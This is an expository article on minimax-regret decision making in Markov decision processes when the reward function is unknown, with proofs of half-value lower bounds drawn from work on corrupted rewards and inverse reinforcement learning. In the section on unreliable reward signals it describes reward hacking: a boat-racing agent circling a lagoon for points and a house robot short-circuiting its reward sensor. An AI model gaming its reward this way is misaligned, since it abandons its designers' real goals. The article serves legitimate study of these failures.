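# Minimax regret in Markov decision processes when the true reward function is unknown

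## What does it mean to choose a policy without knowing the reward?

Minimax regret is a rule for making decisions without probabilities. For each option, the decision maker works out the largest amount by which that option could fall short of the best one available, then chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Statisticians devised the rule for single decisions, but it also applies to Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions. In the problem considered here, an agent knows how its environment will respond to its actions but doesn't know the reward function, which assigns numbers to situations according to how good they are. It must choose a policy, or course of behaviour, without ever learning the reward function. If it knows only the interval in which the rewards lie, then wherever its choices matter at all, every policy risks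 losing at least half of the achievable value.

Regan and Boutilier argue in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) that it is common to know an environment well and the reward poorly. The workings of a system are often stable, and an engineer can learn them from data. Rewards, however, reflect the preferences of the particular people the system serves, and in most settings nobody can observe rewards directly. People also find it very hard to put exact numbers on how strongly they prefer one thing to another. In one of Regan and Boutilier's test cases, a computing system must divide its resources among servers as client demand shifts. The designer has a model of how demand moves and what each reallocation does, but there is no convenient formula for how much an extra unit of resource is worth to a given server. Finding that out takes intensive simulation on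 the server's side.

### The model and the two rooms

An MDP has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and that action. The reward function r gives each state a number. (Regan and Boutilier also let the reward depend on the action, but the definitions below work the same way in either case.) A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count, giving a reward that arrives t steps from now a weight of γᵗ.

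A policy is a rule for choosing an action, possibly at random, in each state or after each history. In the ordinary problem, as Murphy (2025) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent looks for the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. That requires a reward function, which is unknown here.

We use one small example throughout. The agent starts in a hall with two doors, one to room A and the other to room B. Both doors lock behind it, so only the first choice matters. Only the rooms carry reward, so a reward function is a pair of numbers. Under (1, 0), the agent receives 1 for every step in room A and nothing in room B, and under (0, 1) the reverse. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

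What a policy does to the agent's prospects depends only on where the agent spends its time. The visit distribution of a policy records this. For each state s it gives

d(s) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × Pr(the agent is in s at step t),

with the sum running over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. In the example the agent is in the hall at step 0 and in a room ever after, so the policy "always A" has the visit distribution 0.1 for the hall, 0.9 for room A and 0 for room B. "Always B" gives 0.1, 0 and 0.9. An agent that tosses a fair coin in the hall gets 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45.

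The value of a policy is its reward-weighted total:

value = r·d = Σ r(s) × d(s), summed over states.

d(s) is the right quantity because it determines how much r(s) contributes to the expected discounted sum of rewards, Σ γᵗ × E[reward at step t]. The expected reward at step t is the sum over states of r(s) times the probability of being in s at that step. Swapping the order of the two sums shows that the total coefficient of r(s) is d(s)/(1 − γ). Regan and Boutilier leave the factor 1 − γ out of their frequencies, which therefore add up to 1/(1 − γ). Including it makes the value of a policy a weighted average of rewards, on the same scale as the rewards.

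Value is thus linear in the visit distribution. For any reward function, if an agent tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between two policies, its visit distribution is the average of the two policies' distributions, and its value is the average of their values. Value is also linear in the reward function, so doubling every reward doubles the value of every policy.

The visit distributions themselves obey linear equations. The discounted time in a state t must equal what the agent brings there at the start plus what flows in from elsewhere:

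d(t) = (1 − γ) × Pr(start in t) + γ × Σ d(s, a) × P(t | s, a).

Here d(s, a) is the share of discounted time that the agent spends in s while taking action a, P(t | s, a) is the transition probability, and the sum runs over all states and actions. Any non-negative shares that satisfy these equations come from some policy, which takes action a in state s with probability d(s, a) divided by d(s). If d(s) is zero, the agent never visits s, so the policy can choose any action there. The achievable set, which contains every visit distribution that some policy can produce, is therefore a convex polytope, a solid figure with flat faces and finitely many corners. For the two rooms it is a line segment with "always A" at one end, "always B" at the other and the fair coin in the middle.

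### Regret in three stages

The reward set R contains every reward function that might be the true one. Regan and Boutilier leave open where R comes from. An expert may have bounded the rewards, a user may have answered some questions, or someone may have ruled out reward functions that do not fit the user's observed behavior. In the extreme case of total uncertainty, R contains every reward function with values in a fixed interval, and no evidence about the true one will arrive.

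Regan and Boutilier build up the criterion in three stages. With D for the achievable set, they are:

regret(d, r) = max over g in D of (r·g) − r·d

worst-case regret(d) = max over r in R of regret(d, r)

minimax regret = min over d in D of worst-case regret(d)

The first line defines the loss from following a policy under a given reward function, compared with the best policy for that reward function. The second gives the largest such loss over all reward functions in R. The third chooses the policy for which that largest loss is smallest. If the resulting number is δ, then no policy beats the chosen one by more than δ in expected value, whichever reward function in R is the true one. One can read the definition as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an adversary, having seen the policy, picks the reward function in R that makes the agent's loss largest. The adversary is only an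 aid to reading the formula, which doesn't assume that the agent has a real opponent.

Suppose that R contains only (1, 0) and (0, 1). "Always A" has value 0.9 under the first and 0 under the second, and 0.9 is the best that any policy can do under either. The rest of the arithmetic is equally short:

| Policy | Regret under (1, 0) | Regret under (0, 1) | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
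| Always B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Fair coin | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

No other policy has a lower maximum regret than flipping a coin. An agent that enters room A with probability p has regret 0.9 × (1 − p) under the first reward function and 0.9 × p under the second. The larger of the two is smallest when p is one half, so the minimax regret is 0.45. Enlarging R to include every reward function with values between 0 and 1 does not change this. If the rooms give rewards a and b, the coin flip's regret is 0.45 times the difference between a and b, and that difference is at most 1. The hall's reward does not affect the regret because every policy spends the same share of time there.

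The agent still ends up in one room for good after the coin toss, and if it is the wrong room, it loses the full 0.9. The expected loss over the toss is 0.45, which is lower because the adversary knows how the coin is weighted but not how it will land. Randomising helps only when the agent judges its policies by their worst case. An agent that had probabilities for the two reward functions would gain nothing from the coin, because the expected value of a mixture is a weighted mean of the values of its parts and cannot exceed the largest of them.

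The minimax regret criterion goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, who proposed it in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), a review of a book by Abraham Wald. Wald had proposed choosing the act whose largest possible loss is smallest. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) compares the two rules. Savage's rule first subtracts from each act's loss in each state of the world the smallest loss that any act could have achieved in that state, and then chooses the act whose largest remaining loss is smallest. Regan and Boutilier credit Savage with suggesting the criterion but add that he did not endorse it. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954 and later revised, Savage (1972) remarks that nobody else seemed to doubt that the variant was his, but that Wald had more than foreshadowed it.

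The subtraction matters because some of what happens to an agent does not depend on its choices. If R also contains the reward function (−1, −1), under which both rooms are equally bad, every policy has the same worst value, −0.9, and Wald's rule can no longer distinguish the coin from "always A". Savage's rule gives the same verdict as before, because every policy has zero regret under (−1, −1). In an example from Savage's book, two of three coins are of one denomination and the third is of another, and a person must guess whether the odd coin is a penny or a dime. Whatever the guess, the person pays a tax of 10 if it is a penny and receives a bonus of 20 if it is a dime. No guess changes that payment, so it does not enter the loss. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) describes maximum regret more generally as a measure of how much ignorance of the true state lowers the quality of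 decisions.

Savage's simplest example also has the same structure as the two rooms. A person may accept or refuse an even-money bet on some event. Accepting gives zero regret if the event occurs and one unit if it does not, and refusing gives the reverse. These values match the table above without the factor 0.9. The minimax choice is to decide by tossing a fair coin, which gives a worst-case expected regret of one half.

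He disliked the word "regret" and called the quantity "loss" instead, because "regret" was "charged with emotion" and suggested that the person would one day learn how much they had lost. His objection fits the present problem well, since the agent in room A will never know whether room B was better, but this doesn't reduce its loss. "Regret" has nevertheless become the usual term.

### Why the units of reward matter

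Absolute regret, the definition used so far, is a difference between two values, so it depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying a reward function by ten makes every regret ten times as large but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. This doesn't affect the decision when there is only one possible reward function, but when there are several, rescaling one of them can change which policy has the smallest worst-case regret.

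If the first reward function in the two-room example changes from (1, 0) to (10, 0) and the second stays at (0, 1), an agent that enters room A with probability p has regret 9 × (1 − p) under the first and 0.9 × p under the second. These are equal when p is 10/11, so the minimax-regret policy enters room A about 91 per cent of the time. The minimax regret rises from 0.45 to about 0.82. This behaviour is sensible if the factor of ten reflects a real difference in what is at stake, but if it reflects only the choice of units, the agent favours room A for no reason. If R contains a reward function together with all its positive multiples, any policy that is not optimal for that reward function has unlimited worst-case regret. Total uncertainty avoids this by fixing an interval for the rewards, but the size of the regret then depends on the interval's width.

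The obvious repair is to divide by the optimal value. This gives relative regret:

relative regret = (best value − value of the policy) / best value.

Multiplying all rewards by ten now changes nothing, because the ten cancels, but adding a constant still changes the relative regret. Adding c to the reward in every state, including the hall, raises the value of every policy by c, because the visit distribution sums to one. The numerator stays the same, while the denominator increases by c. Under (1, 0), with the hall at zero, the coin has relative regret 0.45/0.9, or one half. Adding 1 to every state reduces this to 0.45/1.9, or about 24 per cent. Subtracting 0.9 makes the best value zero, so the ratio is undefined, and subtracting 1 makes the ratio −4.5. The agent faces the same choice with the same ranking of policies in each case. Relative regret is therefore of little use for a worst-case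 guarantee, because moving the zero point can change one half into any nonzero number.

The remedy is to measure the loss against a gap in place of a level. Let best(r) be the largest value that any policy attains under r, and worst(r) the smallest. Then

proportional regret(d, r) = (best(r) − r·d) / (best(r) − worst(r)).

If r is replaced by m × r + c, with m positive, the value of every policy becomes m times its old value plus c. The numerator and denominator are both differences of values, so c disappears from each, and m cancels between them. Changing the reward function's units or zero point therefore doesn't affect proportional regret. For example, the coin in the hall scores one half under (1, 0) and under (10, 0), and adding a constant to the rewards doesn't change that. Proportional regret always lies between 0 and 1. When the best and worst values differ, an optimal policy scores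 0 and a worst policy scores 1.

The denominator is zero when every policy has the same value, as under (1, 1), where it makes no difference which room the agent enters. Proportional regret is then set to 0 by convention, because no policy can lose anything. The same convention applies when the discount rate is zero and reward depends only on the state, because only the first state counts and the agent doesn't choose it.

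At the other end, with γ = 1, the plain sum of rewards may be infinite. We can instead take the limits of the scaled values as γ approaches 1, which give the single step in the hall no weight. The two rooms give the same proportional regrets for every γ above zero. The factor of 0.9 in the absolute figures is the share of discounted time left after the hall, and it cancels when we compute the proportions.

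Replacing absolute regret with proportional regret in the first of the three stages, and leaving the other two unchanged, gives worst-case and minimax proportional regret. Proportional regret treats every reward function as equally important, even when the agent's choice makes little difference to its return. Under the reward function (0.5, 0.499), choosing the wrong room gives an absolute regret of 0.0009 but a proportional regret of 1, the same as if the rooms' rewards were 1 and 0. Absolute regret is the better measure when the magnitudes of rewards carry information that the agent can trust. If nobody has fixed a common unit for the candidate reward functions, the magnitudes carry no such information, and proportional regret discards nothing useful by ignoring them.

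### A different regret in online learning

Readers who know regret from machine learning probably know it in another sense, from online learning, where an algorithm makes a prediction or choice in each round and then receives some feedback about the result. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, traces the idea from Savage's review to James Hannan's 1957 work on repeated games, so both senses go back to that review. In the foreword to Orabona's book, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi explains that cumulative regret is the number of rounds multiplied by the gap between the algorithm's average loss and that of a comparator, such as the best fixed choice. A good algorithm makes this average gap approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

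Such an algorithm is judged by how fast its total regret grows. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) analyzes a learner that tries two actions with different average payoffs for a while, then commits to the one that looks better. With a suitable trial period, total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and never faster than the square root of that number, even when the two payoffs are very close. A very naive algorithm's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

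None of these rates applies to an agent that receives no feedback on reward. Its regret is a property of a policy it has already chosen. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) uses the word in a similar sense, for the expected suboptimality of a fixed policy over a single episode. Suppose the two-room problem repeats, with the agent returning to the hall every morning. The reward function is the same each day, either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the agent is told each evening what reward it received. If it chooses a room by coin toss on the first day, its expected regret that day is 0.45. By that evening it knows which room has the reward, and it loses nothing afterwards, so its average daily regret falls towards zero. Without the evening report, no plan keeps the worst case below 0.45 a day, so even the best plan has a worst-case total of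 450 after a thousand days.

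## Why can no policy guarantee more than half of the achievable value?

With two rooms, the smallest worst-case regret is 0.45, half of the 0.9 that depends on the choice of room. Favouring one room lowers the agent's regret if that room is the good one and raises it by the same amount if the other is, so its regrets under the two reward functions always add up to 0.9. The larger regret is therefore at least 0.45. The same argument extends to any MDP, because no policy can do well under both a reward function and its negation.

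Two published theorems use this pairing argument. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved the bound for agents that receive a reward signal they cannot trust, measuring the loss in absolute terms. Turner (2022) proved it for the loss as a proportion, with agents that receive no reward signal, in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*.

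### Agents with an unreliable reward signal

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the rewards it observes, which can be systematically wrong. Everitt and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which an agent found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. This earned a high score, but the agent lost every race. The designers wanted progress along the track, so the observed reward in the lagoon was high while the true reward was very low.

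Their model, the corrupt-reward MDP, is an ordinary MDP with a corruption function C added. When the agent is in state s and the true reward there is r(s), it observes C(s, r(s)). If the sensor works, C returns the true reward. In another of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so in that state C returns 1 whatever the true reward is. This is worse than random noise because an agent with a noisy sensor could visit a state many times and average the readings, but a corrupt state gives the same wrong reading on every visit.

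The agent knows which class of corrupt-reward MDPs it may face, but not which member of that class it is in. A policy chooses each action, possibly at random, based on the states, actions and observed rewards so far, so the definition covers every way of learning from the reward signal. Regret here is a difference in expected total true reward over t steps, without discounting.

For the theorem, Everitt and colleagues assume that rewards lie on an evenly spaced grid from 0 to 1. The class contains every true reward function on that grid, combined with every corruption function. Then for every policy π, every starting state and every t,

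worst-case regret(π) ≥ ½ × max over π′ of worst-case regret(π′).

The right-hand side is half the worst-case regret of the worst policy, so even the best policy can at most halve that regret.

### The proof for corrupted rewards

The proof begins by giving every member of the class a partner. For a true reward function r and a corruption function C, define

r⁻(s) = 1 − r(s)

C⁻(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x).

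The grid is symmetric about one half, so 1 − r(s) is also on it, and the class contains both r⁻ and C⁻. In the partner MDP the agent observes

C⁻(s, r⁻(s)) = C(s, 1 − (1 − r(s))) = C(s, r(s)),

which is exactly what it observes in the original. The true rewards are reversed, but the readings are identical. A policy can respond only to what the agent observes, so it takes the same actions with the same probabilities in both MDPs, and the agent visits the same states.

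Suppose the house robot's sensor reads a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 when the robot bakes a cake. The sensor may be accurate, in which case the shower really is better, or it may invert every value, in which case the cake is worth 1 and the shower 0. Everitt and colleagues point out that the robot cannot tell which readings to believe, so it risks doing badly whichever activity it chooses.

Because the agent visits the same states in both MDPs, its two returns have a fixed sum. Let G(π) be the expected total true reward of policy π in the original, and G⁻(π) the total in the partner. At every step the two rewards add up to 1, so

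G(π) + G⁻(π) = t.

(Everitt and colleagues define the total from step 0 but count from step 1 in the proof. Including step 0 makes the constant t + 1, and it cancels in either case.)

The best policy in one MDP is therefore the worst policy in the other. If M is the largest total that any policy attains in the original MDP and m is the smallest, then the largest total in the partner, M⁻, is t − m. The largest regret that any policy can have in the original MDP is M − m, the gap between the best and worst policies.

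Now choose the member of the class for which M − m is largest. For that member, M − m equals the maximum on the right-hand side of the theorem. Any policy π then satisfies

worst-case regret(π) ≥ max{M − G(π), M⁻ − G⁻(π)}

≥ ½ × (M − G(π) + M⁻ − G⁻(π))

= ½ × (M + M⁻ − t)

= ½ × (M − m).

The first line holds because the worst case over the whole class is at least as bad as the worst case over two of its members. The second holds because a maximum is never below an average. The third uses the fixed sum of the returns, and the fourth substitutes t − m for M⁻.

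The third line no longer depends on the policy, so every policy has the same average regret over the pair, including policies that learn, explore or randomize. A designer can influence only how the regret is divided between the two cases.

In the two-room example, suppose the agent spends ten steps in a room after leaving the hall and enters room A with probability 0.7. Its expected total is 7 if the reward is in A and 3 if it is in B, while the best possible total is 10 in either case. The regrets are therefore 3 and 7, which average 5. Changing the probability to 0.5 makes both regrets 5, half of the largest possible loss. Strictly, the partner of a reward function that gives 0 in the hall gives 1 there, but every policy collects that extra reward, so the regrets stay the same.

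The argument also works with discounting. The shares in a visit distribution d add up to one, so r·d and (1 − r)·d also add up to one, and this constant replaces t. Rewards also need not lie between 0 and 1. In the shorter conference version, Everitt and colleagues note that they chose this interval for simplicity and that their results hold more generally. For rewards between a and b, the partner of r is a + b − r.

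### Why the signal does not help

The proof uses the corruption function only to stop the agent from distinguishing r from its partner 1 − r. Because the mirrored corruption is also possible, any reading that supports r supports 1 − r equally well. If the sensor were accurate, the two reward functions would produce different readings, so a policy could behave differently in each case and its returns would no longer have a fixed sum.

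Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since allowing every corruption function removes any connection between the observed and the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, go further and treat an arbitrarily corrupted signal as equivalent to no signal. This equivalence holds for minimax regret because the allowed corruption functions include a broken sensor that reads 0 in every state, whatever the true reward function. With that sensor, every learning rule gets no information and behaves like a policy that ignores the signal. The worst-case regret of any policy is therefore at least as high as that of some policy that ignores the signal. Since the agent can also choose to ignore the signal, the minimax regret is the same with or without it.

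This brings the theorem back to the problem of an agent that never receives evidence about its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann state the bound in that form, for rewards between −1 and 1 that may depend on the action as well as the state:

max over R of regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of regret(π′, R).

Here the partner of R is −R. A policy's values under R and −R add up to zero, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

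### The same bound as a proportion

Turner proposed proportional regret in an appendix to his doctoral thesis, and built the bound from two properties of the measure. One is the invariance described earlier: multiplying a reward function by a positive number or adding a constant leaves proportional regret unchanged. (In Turner's algebra the constant that he subtracts has the wrong scale, but it appears in every term and cancels, so the result stands.)

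The other property concerns negation. If the best and worst values under r differ, and a policy has proportional regret p under r, then it has proportional regret 1 − p under −r. To see this, note that reversing every reward exchanges the best and worst policies:

best(−r) = −worst(r)

worst(−r) = −best(r).

Substituting these into the definition of proportional regret gives

proportional regret(d, −r) = (r·d − worst(r)) / (best(r) − worst(r))

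= 1 − (best(r) − r·d) / (best(r) − worst(r))

= 1 − proportional regret(d, r).

The middle expression in this chain is the share of the gap that the policy keeps under r and, by the first line, also the share it loses under −r. The condition that best and worst differ is necessary because, when every policy has the same value, the convention sets proportional regret to 0 under both r and −r, so the two do not add up to 1.

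Turner's theorem then takes two lines. Suppose that the reward set contains some r whose best and worst values differ, and also some function of the form −m × r + b, with m positive. That function is a rescaled and shifted copy of −r, so any policy has the same proportional regret under it as under −r. If the policy has proportional regret p under r, its worst case over the set is at least the larger of p and 1 − p. Of two numbers that add up to 1, one must be at least ½, so

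worst-case proportional regret ≥ ½.

We can check this for the hall with the table, again using γ = 0.9. The columns show the same two reward functions as before, (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| Probability of entering A | Regret under (1, 0) | Regret under (0, 1) | Average regret | Worst-case proportional regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
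| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.8 |

Everitt et al. and Turner both call their results no-free-lunch theorems. The name comes from Wolpert and Macready's work on optimisation, which showed that all search methods perform equally well on average over every possible problem. The constant column of the table shows a similar equality, so an agent that assigned each reward function the same probability as its partner at the same scale would find all policies equally good.

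### From one pair to total uncertainty

Turner's theorem requires the reward set to contain an opposed pair, and he shows that under total uncertainty it always does. Suppose the reward set contains every function with values between a and b, where a is less than b. It may also contain others, since adding candidates can never lower the worst case. For any r with values in this range, a + b − r also has values in this range, so the set contains the negation of r, shifted by a constant.

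At least one of these functions must also give some policies a higher value than others. Turner derives this from a lemma that the reward functions under which two different visit distributions are both optimal have zero volume among all reward functions. The functions with values between a and b fill a box of positive volume, so some function in the box has a single optimal visit distribution. If the agent can produce any other distribution, that distribution has a lower value under this function.

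If the agent can produce two different visit distributions, they must give some state s different shares of visits. Under the reward function that is b in s and a everywhere else, their values differ by (b − a) times the difference between those shares, which is not zero.

With γ strictly between 0 and 1, the bound applies whenever the agent can produce more than one visit distribution. At γ = 1 only the long run counts, and Turner requires more than one possible long-run distribution of the agent's time. If two corridors lead to the same final room, the choice between them can matter at γ = 0.9, because time in the corridor has some weight, but at γ = 1 that weight vanishes. Turner calls these conditions trivial because without them the agent makes no meaningful choice and every policy has zero proportional regret.

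The lower bound on proportional regret applies even when the range of possible rewards is extremely narrow. An agent that knows every reward lies between 0.5 and 0.5001 has the same bound of one half as an agent that knows only that they lie between 0 and 1. In absolute terms, though, the narrower range makes every possible regret ten thousand times smaller.

### What the half is half of

In both theorems, "achievable value" means the gap between the values of the best and worst policies, not the optimal value itself. Turner's informal summary, that no policy can avoid losing half of its value in the worst case, could suggest otherwise. Suppose that the true rewards in the two rooms are 1 and 0.8. The best policy has value 0.9, the worst has value 0.72, and the fair coin gets 0.81. The coin therefore keeps 90 per cent of the optimal value but loses half of the 0.18 gap.

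Turner uses the gap under the same reward function that produces the regret, whereas Everitt and colleagues use the largest gap under any reward function in the class. The absolute bound can therefore be very small in an environment where choices matter little. If an agent must walk down a corridor for 990 steps and then spends 10 steps in one of two rooms, no choice can change its total reward by more than 10. The lower bound on its absolute regret is 5 out of a possible total of 1,000, but the lower bound on its proportional regret is still one half, because the rewards from the forced steps cancel in both the numerator and the denominator.

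When the partners have the same scale, the two bounds are equivalent. Since r and 1 − r have the same gap, multiplying a proportional regret of at least one half by that gap gives an absolute regret of at least half the gap. Applying this to the reward function with the largest gap gives Armstrong and Mindermann's version of the theorem.

When partners have different scales, only the proportional bound holds. In the earlier example with reward functions (10, 0) and (0, 1), the largest gap is 9, but an agent that enters room A with probability 10/11 has a worst-case absolute regret of about 0.82, far below half of that, 4.5. It does so by neglecting the function with the smaller rewards. Its proportional regret is 1/11 under (10, 0) but 10/11 under (0, 1), well above one half. Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem by including every function on a fixed grid, so that each one has a partner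 of equal scale.

### What the proofs require

Each proof uses only two of the vast number of reward functions possible under total uncertainty. The proportional bound holds as long as the reward set contains one opposed pair, even if other candidates are excluded. The number of candidates therefore matters much less than whether any two of them conflict completely. For example, if the agent knew that room B was worth 0 and room A was worth somewhere between 0 and 1, it would still have infinitely many candidates, but "always A" would have no regret under any of them. Pairs that conflict only partly give weaker bounds.

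The agent's choices must also affect how much reward it gets under the paired reward functions. If one function gives the hall a reward of 1, the other gives it 0, and both give the rooms equal rewards, the agent has no regret under either function, whatever it chooses. Such a pair does not limit what a policy can guarantee.

Finally, the policy cannot depend on which reward function is true. Turner assumes that the agent has no access to the true reward function, and Everitt and colleagues use corruptions that make the readings identical. Without this condition the limit would fail, because an agent that could read the true reward function on the wall of the hall would go to the better room and have no regret. Turner accordingly notes that an agent can have lower worst-case regret, even with every reward function as a candidate, if a supervisor corrects it later.

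The bound holds even for an agent that can predict the consequences of every action perfectly, because both proofs reverse the rewards and leave the transition probabilities unchanged. It also holds for policies that randomise or depend on the past. Everitt and colleagues include these policies from the start. Turner defines policies as deterministic rules that depend only on the current state, but his argument uses only the fact that a policy's value is the sum of rewards weighted by its visit distribution, which is true of these policies too.

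The worst-case loss is at least one half, but the theorems don't guarantee that an agent can achieve a loss that low. "Always A" has a worst-case proportional regret of 1, which is consistent with the theorems. The fair coin does achieve one half in the hall, but no policy could if there were a third locked room, because an adversary could put all the reward in the room the agent was least likely to enter. The agent would enter that room with probability at most one third, so it would lose at least two thirds of the achievable value.

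## When is the true reward impossible to learn?

The lower bound of one half holds only if the agent cannot tell a reward function from its negation. Everitt and colleagues ensure this by allowing every possible sensor failure. But an agent that works for a person can usually also get evidence by watching what the person does. Inferring reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. If the owner of the two rooms enters room A every day, an observer would normally conclude that she prefers it.

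Armstrong and Mindermann show that this conclusion rests on an assumption about the owner's rationality, and that her behaviour cannot confirm it.

### What behaviour reveals

In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, a person has a reward function R and a planner p, which maps reward functions to policies, so her behaviour is the policy π = p(R). The planner contains all of her rationality, biases and mistakes. The model assumes that the observing agent knows π completely, including what the person would do in states she never reaches, so it has nothing more to learn by watching. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π, and the agent has to find the right pair among the compatible ones.

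Behaviour alone does not rule out any reward function. Let p be the planner that returns the observed policy π regardless of the reward function it receives, like someone who acts from pure habit. Then p(R) = π for any R, so the pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour.

Negation works as well. For any planner p, define −p by

(−p)(R) = p(−R).

Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. If p is perfectly rational, −p always chooses the worst policy for the reward function it receives, so a rational person with R and a perverse person with −R do the same thing in every state. For an owner who always enters room A, three of the possible explanations are:

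| Planner | Reward function | Regret if the agent enters A | Regret of a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.45 |
| Perverse | (0, 1) | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Habit | (0, 1) | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Behaviour can't reveal the scale or zero point of the rewards, but neither affects the ranking of policies. Watching a rational person in a single environment may reveal too little about her reward function, but an observer can fix that by watching her in many. More environments don't help against the perverse planner, because it reverses its choices in all of them.

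Armstrong and Mindermann apply the half bound to this problem by treating the person's behaviour as a corrupted version of the optimal policy. The negated planner serves as the mirrored corruption function, so the pairing argument still holds. An agent that hedges can at best limit its worst-case regret to half the gap between the best and worst policies. An agent that settles on one compatible R and maximises it loses the entire gap if −R is the true reward function.

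They compare the result to Hume's argument that no description of what is the case implies what ought to be. In terms of probability, the chance of seeing π if the reward function is R is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summed over planners,

and this has no value until someone supplies P(p). Suppose an observer thinks (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally likely and is 99 per cent sure that the owner is rational, with the remaining 1 per cent on perversity. Seeing her enter room A then makes (1, 0) 99 per cent likely. If the observer had thought rationality and perversity equally likely, the same observation would have left the two reward functions at 50 per cent each.

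### Does simplicity settle the sign?

Researchers usually escape no-free-lunch results by favouring simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't solve the problem here, even though a perverse planner may look like a needless complication. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object.

The argument starts with three compatible pairs that nobody would accept as a description of a person. The first combines the habit planner with a reward of zero everywhere. The second combines a greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 for doing what π does and 0 otherwise. The third reverses the signs of both the greedy planner and its reward function. Each pair needs only a few more lines of code than π itself. No compatible pair can be much simpler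 than π, because applying the planner to the reward function produces π. The three degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest compatible pairs.

The same reasoning applies to negation. Two sign changes turn a program for (p, R) into a program for (−p, −R), and two more turn it back, so the two pairs' complexities differ by at most a small constant. The size of the constant depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could rig a language to express the right pair in a single character, and they assume a reasonable language in which operations such as negation take little code.

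Even if an agent discards every compatible pair except those close to the minimum complexity, the greedy planner's reward function and its negative both remain. If the agent can choose whether to copy the person's actions or avoid them, these two reward functions form an opposed pair, so every policy still has a worst-case proportional regret of at least one half.

Weighting the hypotheses by simplicity works slightly better than using simplicity as a cut-off. If each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's probability, and the negated pair is ten bits longer, the odds against it are about a thousand to one. But the true pair could just as easily be the longer one. Penalising slow programs doesn't help either, because the habit planner ignores its input and runs about as fast as π.

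Armstrong and Mindermann also make the stronger conjecture that any reasonable pair, meaning one that fits human judgements about rationality, is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable pair has to specify how large each bias is. In one anchoring experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to capture such differences. Judgements of rationality also vary between cultures, between people in the same culture, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions. Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for extracting preferences from behaviour but have not found one.

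Critics of the paper have disputed this conjecture in online discussion, suggesting that the intended pair may itself be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If people act by applying something like p to something like R, then the shortest program for π already contains both. The degenerate pairs, which are built out of π, would then be slightly longer, and a search for the simplest explanation would reach the intended pair first. Human biases are complicated, but so is the behaviour, and on this view only the difference in complexity matters. The critics add that the same argument would count against using simplicity in physics. A physicist could "explain" the history of the universe with empty initial conditions and a law that lists every event, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

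One reply is that a reasonable pair determines both the behaviour and how far the person falls short of her goals in each state. For the degenerate pairs this shortfall is trivial, but for a reasonable pair it is a large table of numbers. Unless some short program can compute that table from π, the reasonable pair must be longer than the degenerate ones. The critics answer that this assumes what is in dispute, because their hypothesis implies that such a program exists. A reply to the comparison with physics is that a wrong division between laws and initial conditions still predicts every event correctly, whereas an agent that divides behaviour wrongly will maximise the wrong reward function. But the division in physics does matter for questions about what would have happened otherwise, so the two cases differ less than this reply suggests.

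The disagreement is therefore about whether the intended pair is more complex than the behaviour. Neither side has a proof, and the critics are right that absolute complexity doesn't settle it. The half bound holds either way. Even if the intended pair is the simplest of all, its negation is almost as simple, and a minimax-regret agent that keeps both in its reward set gets the same guarantee.

### Rewards that exist but are never perceived

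A reward can also be hidden when no other person's psychology is involved. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the example of a donor in Dominica who pays to protect someone in Africa from malaria. The donor cares about the result but usually doesn't see it when it happens, and may never see it.

A simple example has three states, worth ½, 1 and 0, and two actions. The agent starts in the state worth ½. Under one hypothesis, the first action always leads to the state worth 1 and the second to the state worth 0. Under the other, the reverse is true. The agent can't tell the three states apart, so it never gets any information about which hypothesis is correct.

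In this example the agent knows the rewards but is unsure of the transitions. If we name each state after the action that led to it, we get the two rooms again, except that the agent can now move between them. With γ = 0.9, an agent that knows the right hypothesis collects ½ at the start and a discounted total of 9 afterwards, or 9.5 in all. By the pairing argument, the total of an agent that doesn't know averages 5 over the two hypotheses. Its average regret is therefore 4.5, or 0.45 after multiplying by 1 − γ. This is the same as in the hall, so being able to change rooms doesn't help an agent that can't tell which room is better.

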